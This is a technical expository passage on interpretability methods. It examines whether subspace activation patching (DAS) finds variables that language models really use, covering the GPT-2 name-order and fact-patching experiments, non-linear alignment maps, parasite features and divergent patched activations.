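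Whether the third unit or the mix carries the input to the output depends on the choice of coordinates. The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 is perpendicular to the mix. Patching along it gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, so the output moves by the intended amount but in the wrong direction. In coordinates made of the mix, this perpendicular direction and the third unit, the network computes x − x + x. The mix then does carry the input to the output, and the perpendicular direction cancels its contribution. Makelov and colleagues give another rotation in which the mix carries the whole signal by itself, while one of the other two coordinates is disconnected and the other is dormant. They accept that the labels are artificial in this network, so their case rests on real models, where a change of coordinates cannot so easily remove the boundaries between attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream.

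### The order of two names in GPT-2 Small

The main experiment uses the indirect object task, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed a letter to" with the name that appears only once, Anna. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, and the earlier analysis had found no significant contribution from it, so it is a good place to look for a patch that works through a subspace the model does not use.

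Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in the 3,072 hidden activations of that MLP and another in the 768 entries of the residual stream after layer 8. The prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name. The test prompts used a sentence template, names, objects and places that had not appeared in training.

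They measured the effect mainly by the logit difference, which is the score the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the repeated one. It averages about 3.3, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name. The fractional logit difference decrease is

1 − (logit difference with the patch) / (logit difference without it)

This measure is 0% if the patch does nothing and 100% if the patch entirely removes the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

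The test for the illusion splits each direction into two perpendicular parts. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. The part of the direction in this null space is disconnected, meaning it cannot affect the MLP's output, and the other part lies in the row space. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so the test uses the query matrices of three name mover heads as a stand-in for the output matrix. Together they respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions.

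| What the patch replaces | MLP, logit difference decrease | MLP, IIA | Residual stream, logit difference decrease | Residual stream, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the null-space part has no effect by itself, but removing it cuts the effect of the patch from 46.7% to 13.5%. Replacing the entire MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident of the right answer. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. The null-space part also separates the two name orders much better than the row-space part. These results fit the theory's account of a disconnected direction combined with a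 dormant one.

In the residual stream, the first three patches have similar effects, and other evidence connects the direction DAS found there to the known mechanism. Its cosine with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the heads known to write the signal wrote different amounts along the DAS direction for the two name orders. DAS therefore found a direction that the model uses in the residual stream, although the one it found elsewhere is apparently unused.

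Searching longer and over more dimensions did not remove the problem. With 100-dimensional subspaces, the decrease was 62% in the MLP and 190% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues then split every basis vector into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the resulting 200-dimensional subspace. After this split, the decrease was 17% in the MLP and 200% in the residual stream. Only the MLP patch weakened, because only that patch depended on combining the two parts.

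In the most telling control, the researchers ran DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the same size as the real MLP's. They patched along the direction DAS found and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. The patch's effect evidently depends on where the MLP sits in the network, since random weights cannot contain a learned variable for name order.

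### Why other layers should allow the same patch

The random MLP suggests a general argument. Suppose one component writes a variable to a direction in the residual stream and a later component reads it there, with an unrelated MLP in between. The MLP's hidden activations depend on the residual stream, so they will usually vary with the variable, including in the null space of the output matrix, which provides the disconnected direction. In the models examined, the output matrix also has full rank, so every change in the residual stream can be produced by some hidden direction. The one that produces the change the later component reads provides the dormant direction.

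The argument is most likely to fail at the nonlinear function inside the MLP, which could scramble the variable. Makelov and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Small whether differences between activations keep their geometry after that function and a projection onto the null space. A linear fit had an r² of about 0.8 or more in every layer except the first. They expect such a subspace in every MLP between a component that writes the variable and one that reads it, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation. This is good reason to expect such directions to exist, but it doesn't determine how strongly patching them will change the output.

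### Facts and edits to the weights

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used 40 pairs of facts and fitted a separate DAS direction to each pair, patching at many layers. In one pair, they patched from the last token of "The Colosseum" into the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", trying to make the model place the tower in Rome. Patching along the DAS directions often changed the answer. Patching along only their row-space parts did not, and patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect.

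The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), reported that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part. The patch therefore drew mostly on variation that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

These patches have a close relative among methods for editing models. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix W:

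W′ = W + abᵀ

For any input u, the edit adds (b·u)a to the MLP's output. A patch along v from a source activation u_s into a base activation u_b changes that output by ((u_s − u_b)·v)Wv. If a is this change and b is any vector with b·u_b = 1, the edit and the patch give exactly the same MLP output at the patched token of the base prompt. ROME uses the b that disturbs other activations least.

In the three-unit network, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, the patch along the mix raises the output by 4. The edit with a = 4 and b = (1, 0, 0) produces the same increase by changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), so an input of 1 now gives 5. This gives an outgoing weight to the unit that had none. Unlike the patch, the edit applies to every input, so an input of 2 now gives 10. In GPT2-XL, replacing the patches with such edits made a negligible difference to the predictions on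 the patched prompts.

Conversely, Makelov and colleagues found interventions on one-dimensional subspaces that closely match ROME edits in layers 20 to 35. These interventions remove a scaled projection instead of copying a value from a source. Leaving out the null-space part nearly eliminated their effect. This may explain why edits succeed even in layers where other tests do not locate the fact, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. An edit may work through any path that produces the new answer, so its success does not show that the layer had stored the old one.

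### The objections from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the results are discoveries about distributed representations and should not be called an "illusion". They accept that subspaces of this kind will be common. Activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these need not be perpendicular to the null space of the later layers, so a useful direction may also have a large null-space part. If further work showed that patches do exploit such geometry in language models, they would regard it as evidence of "latent causal structure".

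Their first specific objection is that the row-space test rejects a direction that both sides consider faithful. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). The output weights (0, 2, 1) span the row space, so the unit splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

with the null-space part first. Wu and colleagues insert the row-space part into the patching formula as it stands. For a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with (0, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output by 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the intended effect is left. By the standard applied to GPT-2, the third unit would count as an illusion.

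Their second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction has an IIA of 4.2%. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model solves the task about 91.6% of the time and the earlier Alpaca study reached IIAs around 85%. Their own replication gave 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also traced where the signal enters, and found an IIA of 11% before layer 8 and 48% at the output of that layer's attention. No single head in the layer gave more than 0%, so several heads seem to write the signal jointly.

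They also criticise the logit difference measure because a large percentage decrease can correspond to a trivial change. If two names share all the probability and the patch lowers one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 starts much further from an even split. Its average logit difference is 3.3, so a decrease of 46.7% lowers the odds from 27:1 to about 6:1. The patch rarely changes the answer, but it considerably changes the model's confidence. Makelov and colleagues add that the original signal comes from several components, and that three contributions of this size would reverse the preference.

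The third objection is to the factual recall experiment, where each direction was learned from one pair of facts and not tested on others. DAS has many learned parameters and can overfit a single pair. A direction that always makes the model answer "Rome" also matches a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer whatever the question. This is a strong objection to treating those directions as representations of facts, but a weaker one to the link with rank-one editing, which also aims to change one particular fact.

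The two groups disagree less about overfitting than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on prompts with only two names and found a large gap between training and test results, though the overfitted directions were still weak in layers where no general solution existed. In the conference version of their paper, they write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote that version.

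Both groups also agree that this MLP does not carry name order in normal use, and a researcher who relied on IIA would not have thought that it did. Neither experiment produced a high IIA on new prompts at a place known to play no part in the task, which is the result that would most trouble a careful user of DAS.

### Rescaling changes the result of the test

The 20% figure depends on how the row-space part is scaled. Wu and colleagues used it at its own length, √0.2 or about 0.45, which they mention only in a footnote to their reply. But the patching formula replaces one projection with another only when the vector has length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching along the subspace that the row-space part spans, which calls for rescaling the part to length 1.

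The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The hidden values for inputs 1 and 5 differ by 4/√5 along this vector. The patch adds 4/√5 times the vector, or (0, 1.6, 0.8), which raises the output by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, from 1 to 5. This is the full intended effect, so the third unit passes the test.

According to the footnote, the original code does rescale the two parts, and this makes the supposed illusion even larger. For the row-space patch, rescaling has the opposite effect. The patch formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back, so rescaling a vector of length 0.45 to length 1 multiplies the patch's effect by 1/0.45² ≈ 5. The effect rises from 20% to 100%, which closes the gap between the full direction and its row-space part.

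However, the suspect mix also passes, since its row-space part points along (0, 2, 1) too. The same is true of any direction that affects the output, because a single output has only one row-space direction. After rescaling, the row-space parts of all these directions are the same vector.

| Patched direction | Effect of the full direction | Row-space part at its own length | Row-space part rescaled to length 1 |
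|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Mix of the first and second units | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the test on the row-space part even favours the suspect direction. So with one output, neither version of the test can identify the third unit as the carrier. The counterexample from Wu and colleagues does not work against the rescaled test, but the three-unit network also can't show that the rescaled test detects an illusion.

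The objection to the toy calculation does not overturn the result for GPT-2's MLP. The MLP's output matrix has 768 rows, so two directions can have very different row-space parts. Rescaling also lets a faithful direction pass the test if it contains the entire difference between the inputs, however large its null-space part is. Suppose the base and source activations differ by δ only along f = n cos β + r sin β, with n in the null space and r in the row space. Patching along f changes the MLP's output by δ sin β times the response to r. Patching along r alone changes it by the same amount, because the two activations differ by δ sin β along r. The MLP direction had a row-space part of length 0.75, so rescaling should have increased that part's effect by a factor of about 1.8, but it still reached only 13.5%.

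### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) avoids splitting the direction by comparing each learned patch with one that copies the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no search, so its effect comes from the network alone. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. This means one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

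In the three-unit network, the mix contributes 100%, the opposite direction −100% and the third unit 100%, which add up to exactly 100%. For the MLP in GPT-2, the direction gives 46.7% and the whole activation gives −8%, so the rest of the activation must contribute roughly −55 percentage points.

For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is approximately

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖)

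where Δ is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For a change of 1 in the input of the three-unit network, Δ = (1, 0, 1) and g = (0, 2, 1), so the maximum is ½(1 + √10) = 2.08. Some direction thus moves the output by more than twice the intended amount. A search that always rewards a larger effect will tend toward it.

Patching a subspace can work in practice even when the model does not use it. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS with a cross-entropy loss throughout six small language models. At 16,489 of 18,221 places, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even together with one other part of the same layer. These effects were mostly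 small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, so the training objective was largely responsible for it.

Patching the residual stream direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream. The larger reduction is not evidence that the direction isolates name order more cleanly. The evidence that the model uses the direction comes from the heads that write to it and the heads that read from it.

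Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, partly because everything at a token position must pass through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. This helps when the residual stream carries the relevant information and the MLP does not, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the patched subspace. The hidden layer of the three-unit network is also a complete bottleneck, yet the suspect patch works perfectly there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) adds a second precaution by choosing subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, without optimizing for the effect of a patch. The illusory split would score poorly on independence because the values on its two sides depend strongly on each other.

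Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether effects larger than that of patching the whole activation are illusions or hidden structure. Their comparison also can't distinguish the candidates in the three-unit network, because patching the mix, the third unit or the whole hidden layer has the same effect.

### What happens when the weights change

The candidates do come apart when the network changes. Neither side of the dispute considers this, but it takes only a small extension of the toy example. Let

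w₁ = (c, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, d, 1)

so that c = 1 and d = 2 give the original network. The hidden values are (cx, 0, x), and the output is 0·cx + d·0 + 1·x = x. The network copies its input for every c and d, so no test of its behaviour can distinguish one choice from another.

Now freeze the old suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Base and source differ by c(x′ − x)/√2 along it, so the patch adds c(x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units. The first has no outgoing weight and the second has weight d. The output therefore changes by

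(cd/2)(x′ − x)

which is cd/2 of the intended effect. Patching the third unit always gives the full effect. Two other frozen directions are worth comparing. In the original network, the difference between activations points along (1, 0, 1), which is what a difference of means would find, and the output responds most strongly along (0, 2, 1). Patches along these have (1 + c)/2 and (1 + 2d)/5 of the intended effect.

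| c | d | Suspect mix (1, 1, 0) | Third unit (0, 0, 1) | Old difference of means (1, 0, 1) | Old output gradient (0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | −2 | −100% | 100% | 100% | −60% |
| 3 | 2 | 300% | 100% | 200% | 100% |

All four directions work perfectly in the original network. After a change that preserves every output, the suspect patch's effect can weaken, disappear, reverse or overshoot. The difference of means and the gradient can also fail, because each includes one of the idle units. Only the third unit is independent of both c and d.

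On the copying task, the gradients of the loss with respect to c and d are zero, even when the output is wrong. The gradient for c is zero because the first unit has no outgoing weight, and the gradient for d is zero because the second unit is always 0. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, or training on other inputs could still change c and d, and training on the copying task would not change them back. If both shrink by 10%, the suspect patch keeps 81% of its effect.

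Refitting the subspace can be misleading. With c = 1 and d = −2, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 has the full intended effect. A researcher who refitted within the first two units would find this direction, at 90° to the old one, and might conclude that the variable had rotated, even though the third unit carried it throughout.

What the example shows depends on the choice of coordinates, which is disputed. Varying c and d changes weights that are idle when we describe the network unit by unit. In the rotated coordinates, where the mix carries the whole signal, we can vary a different pair of idle weights, and then patching the mix always works while patching the third unit can fail. Training might also move the signal to another unit. With the weights w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (1, 2, 0), the network copies the input through the first unit, so patching the third does nothing. The third unit's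 advantage is that patching it can fail only if the weights along its own path change.

The parts are less arbitrary in a transformer, because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on individual hidden units and the residual stream passes around the MLP. For the MLP direction in GPT-2, c corresponds to how strongly name order shows up in the null space of the output matrix. As long as that matrix stays fixed, c doesn't affect the output on any prompt, so the loss doesn't directly constrain it. d corresponds to the response to the dormant direction, which is dormant only on prompts like those in the experiment. The model may use that direction on other text, and training on that text may keep it where it is. How quickly fine-tuning weakens such a patch therefore has to be measured, and neither group tested the old direction in GPT-2 after further training.

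Refitting a subspace after each update wouldn't show whether it kept its role. DAS found an effective direction even after the researchers had replaced all of the MLP's learned weights with random ones, so each new search could keep producing patches that work at a place where the model never used the variable.

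## Does high intervention accuracy show that a feature is real?

The misleading patch in GPT-2's MLP relied on a null space, but later work found that interventions can mislead without one. If a search can transform the activations freely enough, it can match a network to an algorithm that the network does not carry out.

The transformation, called an alignment map, is an invertible function φ that re-expresses an activation so that the hypothesised variable occupies one or a few coordinates. In ordinary DAS, φ is a rotation, but patching works the same way with other maps. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, requires only that φ be invertible.

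### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ may be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of tokens are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
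- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer, with no tie.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

These are weak conditions for a language model to meet. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1.

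The proof constructs the map φ explicitly. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and there are three possible inputs. Let φ send their activations to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so either can stand for any variable that the algorithm computes from the input. Copying the first coordinate of the second input into the first input gives (2, 1), which no input produces. φ can therefore map any unused activation to (2, 1), and the proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Copying coordinates between inputs creates only countably many such mixtures, but each answer has uncountably many activations, so an unused one is always available.

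A map of this kind is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. For each answer, the network contributes little more than an activation that triggers it. Patching between two different inputs always produces an activation that the network never reaches by itself.

The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They first used a network of three 16-unit layers on the equality task from the original DAS experiments, which compares two pairs of objects. Rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two comparisons. This difference disappeared with the non-linear maps, which gave a nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex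 maps still gave an IIA above 80%.

The same happened in language models. This experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the algorithm's one variable was name order, as in the GPT-2 experiment. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to name the right person. But the non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the ability to do it must have come from the map.

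The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every checkpoint, including those from before the model could do the task. The IIA of a rotation roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Rotations therefore seem to be the better measure, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. However, a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so rotations may also add something that the model lacks.

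Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and more flexible maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a flexible map can find variables that aren't there. There is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and researchers never settled the same question when they faced it earlier with probes.

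In practice, the flexible maps failed to align the equality network with an algorithm that stores the first object itself, and accuracy stayed near 50%. A map trained on 1,000 examples exceeded 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million did not exceed 55%. In the name task, the maps failed when test prompts used names absent from training, so much of the near-perfect score depended on having seen the names before.

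### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps does not prevent an intervention from connecting things that are separate in the model. Its first example is a hypothetical neuron added to a model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves as before. But copying the value along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number, from "the woman" to "the man", changes the verb from "is" to "are". The same can happen in a real model without an added neuron, because real models already represent gender, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". The direction that distinguishes the two subjects may therefore be one that the model uses for another purpose.

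Let f(x) be a property of the input x that is either 0 or 1, and let g(x, v) be the output that should follow if that property had the value v.

- A discriminative direction is a unit vector D with a threshold δ_D such that D·h > δ_D for every activation h with f = 1, and D·h < −δ_D for every activation with f = 0.
- A steering direction is a unit vector S with a threshold δ_S such that the network outputs g(x, 1) whenever S·h > δ_S, and g(x, 0) whenever S·h < −δ_S.

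An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses a difference along direction D to push activations along direction S, even though D and S are causally independent in the model. Sutter and colleagues define this independence only informally. They count D and S as independent if the directions concern unrelated properties, such as gender and verb number in English, or if moving along D doesn't affect what S does.

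Linear maps make the connection easy because they separate reading from writing. A one-dimensional patch under any invertible linear map has the form

h* = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b)) w

where r is the direction along which the patch measures the difference between source and base, and w is the direction along which it adds the result. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general linear map only needs r·w = 1, so it can read along D and write largely along S.

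The theorem uses three measurements of the model's activations, centred on zero along both directions. The gap is the smallest distance between any activation's value along S and the steering thresholds. The maximum is the largest absolute value along S. The spread is the largest difference along D between two activations of the same class. If D and S are not parallel and

gap / spread > (maximum + δ_S) / (2δ_D)

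then some invertible linear map makes the patched network behave as if f controlled g. In words, the classes must be tight and far apart along D, compared with how far an activation has to travel along S to change the output.

To see why, let k be the push along S per unit of difference along D. Activations of opposite classes differ by more than 2δ_D, so k must exceed the right-hand side of the condition to push even the most distant base past the threshold. Activations of the same class differ by at most the spread, so k must stay below the left-hand side to leave their output unchanged. The condition guarantees that some k satisfies both bounds.

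Suppose the two classes lie just beyond ±0.5 along D and reach no further than ±0.6, all values along S are between −0.3 and 0.3, and the steering threshold is 1. The gap is 0.7, the spread 0.1 and the maximum 0.3, so k can be anything between 1.3 and 7. With k = 2, a patch between classes pushes the activation by at least 2, which crosses the threshold from any starting point, and a patch within a class pushes it by at most 0.2. A rotation can't amplify in this way. No mix of perpendicular D and S would carry an activation further than 0.9 along S here, so a patch along such a mix would never reach the threshold. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, which requires δ_D to exceed the maximum plus δ_S. Rotations can therefore find parasites too, but only where the discriminative direction is strong.

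The linear theorem also requires the unpatched network to give the algorithm's answer, a condition the paper doesn't list. This is necessary because patching an input into itself changes nothing, whatever map is used. A model that adds correctly meets the condition, but a normal English model doesn't meet it for the false gender rule, because it follows "the woman" with "is". The gender experiment therefore tests whether patching gender can switch the verb, not whether the whole rule fits the model.

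### Gender, verbs and the carried one

The experiments used maps only slightly more general than rotations. Each map rotated the whole activation, then applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The intervention patched the first of the two resulting coordinates.

In pythia-1b, the researchers trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and tested them on 50 others. The richer maps made gender strongly control verb number across layers, while rotations did so less consistently. At the best layer of another model, Qwen2-1.5B, the patch multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the richer map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT2-medium the figures were about 12 and 13, so restricting the search to rotations did not reduce the effect there.

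This result is harmless in itself because no researcher would propose that gender sets the number of an English verb. Addition is a more serious case. To add 27 and 64, a person sums 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. The MIB benchmark included the carried 1 as a plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although rotations had failed to find it. The search succeeded with the richer map at layer 20. Patching from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81, and the trained patches reliably had such effects on new sums.

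When Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that never carried would get only about 55% of random sums right. The plane may contribute a little, but the model adds almost as well without it.

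This is strong evidence with a known weakness. Other components can compensate when a researcher removes one, and the model may hold the carry in several places. A second experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers kept the carry as the input property but trained the patch to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The patch worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Carrying has nothing to do with adding 7 to a sum, so the success of the patch that adds or subtracts 10 is only weak evidence of how the model carries. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

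They also mapped each learned plane. For each point, they moved a random test prompt's activation there and recorded how the output changed. In the two parasitic cases, the unpatched prompts formed two clusters in a central region where the output didn't change. The clusters were separated along one diagonal, and the regions where the output did change were separated along the other. The output therefore depended on a direction along which the two classes did not differ.

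The result was different for a variable that the model really uses. When the same method aligned subject number with verb number in pythia-1b, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. The discriminative and steering directions could coincide, so the method itself does not force them to be perpendicular. However, the picture covers only two dimensions, so it can show that the learned plane combines unrelated directions but can't rule out a genuine variable outside that plane.

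Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusion as a special case in which D lies in a null space and S is dormant. Wu and colleagues object that a faithful direction may also extend into a null space. Their objection is weaker against the gender patch, where the complaint is that the model has no rule linking the two properties.

### Activations that no input produces

Both kinds of false alignment depend on putting the network into a state its inputs would not have caused. Satchel Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations of the class it is supposed to imitate (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*).

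Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes aligned with the axes contain every such mixture of their points. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in Llama-family models for three methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. For all three, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

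Such divergence doesn't invalidate the methods, because some of it has no effect on the claim being tested. The simplest example is a change within the null space of the next matrix. In a less trivial example, two variables rise and fall together, and one affects the output only through its sign. Patching a low value of this variable into an activation with a high value of the other creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same as long as the sign does. The patch would then support a claim about which directions matter, but it might mislead someone studying what happens in the layers in between.

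Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the kind under study. In one of the paper's examples, a unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network answers "A", as intended, but only because of this unit, whereas natural class A inputs produce that answer through two other units.

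The change can also stay dormant until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third possible answer, C, to the network. When the signal is absent, the patched activation gives A, as intended. When the signal's strength is 1, the same patch gives C, although no unpatched input would. A researcher who tested the patch only in the original context would conclude that it worked.

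Their remedy adds a term to the training of the alignment map. For each patch, they collect natural activations that already have the combination of variable values the patch should produce, and average them into a reference, h_ref. The counterfactual latent loss penalises distance from this reference:

L_CL = ½‖h* − h_ref‖² − ½ cos(h*, h_ref)

The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus εL_CL. In the price-range task that Wu and colleagues used to introduce Boundless DAS, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

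A modified version compares only the parts of the activations that lie in the variable's subspace, and it can fully replace the DAS loss. The search then no longer optimizes for control of the output, so it is not directly pushed toward hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with ten classes. Replacing the DAS loss reduced divergence along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA went from 0.997 to 0.999. The new maps also worked better on a group of classes held out of training. Across these runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the held-out classes. The artificial setting is much simpler than a language model, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

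### Tests that support a claim of use

A high IIA shows that changing the subspace is sufficient to change the output. Showing that the model uses the subspace also requires evidence that it is necessary. Removing it should damage the behaviour much more than removing random subspaces of the same size, but removing the supposed carry subspace did not. A null result is weaker evidence than a large drop, since the model may compensate or hold a second copy. A large drop is also ambiguous, because setting a coordinate to zero can produce an unnatural activation. Replacing the coordinate with its average reduces this risk.

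Checking whether patched activations are natural requires comparing them with the right examples. The gender patch moves "the man" into a region that plural subjects routinely occupy, so a comparison with all English text might show nothing unusual. A comparison with activations for "the woman", which the patch is meant to imitate, would show the difference. Sometimes the right examples don't exist. For instance, no natural example matches 27 + 64 with the carry removed, because ones digits that add up to 11 always produce a carry. For such cases, Grant and colleagues suggest taking the part of the patched activation that nearby natural activations can't account for, adding it to many other natural activations, and checking whether any outputs change.

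If a model uses a variable, we should also be able to find components that write different values to the subspace when the variable differs, and later components that respond to those values. Makelov and colleagues found both for name order in GPT-2's residual stream. For a patch under a linear map, a quick version of this test is to patch only along the reading direction, using it for writing too. The output should still change if the model uses that direction, but the effect should largely vanish in a parasite, where the model doesn't respond to the direction that distinguishes the inputs.

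The same search should fail on hypotheses that are known to be false. Running it on an untrained network, or with a false target such as "a carry adds 7", measures how much accuracy the alignment map can produce on its own. If the score is as high in these controls as it is for the hypothesis being tested, it is not evidence for that hypothesis.

Finally, the patch has to work on inputs that weren't used in the search. The non-linear maps failed on new names, but a parasite would still have worked, as another experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows. They trained a patch in Llama-3.1-8B so that the topic of a review, entertainment or food, controlled whether the model called it positive or negative. All the nouns and adjectives in the test were new, and the patch still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The topic and sentiment directions were both general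 properties of the model, so the false connection between them carried over to new words.

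## Does a subspace keep its meaning when the prompt changes?

A subspace that passes these tests has passed them only on particular prompts. A new prompt can change the values along its directions even though the weights stay the same. If a frozen probe then gives a different score, the direction may carry the same variable at a new value, or it may now carry a different variable, in which case its role has changed and the old label is wrong. To serve as an interface, a subspace must keep the same role across prompts, though its values can change.

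### A price check under new instructions

Some of the best evidence for stability comes from a 2023 study in which Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to say whether a price lay between two bounds. They fitted Boundless DAS on one kind of prompt, froze the rotation and repeated the patches on changed prompts. In one test they put unrelated text before the instruction, and in another they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In a third they fitted the rotation on a single price range, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51 dollars.

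| Prompts | Variables patched | Model's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, varying range | Both bounds | 85% | 86% |
| Unrelated text in front | Both bounds | 84% | 83% |
| "True" or "False" as the answer | Both bounds | 84% | 83% |
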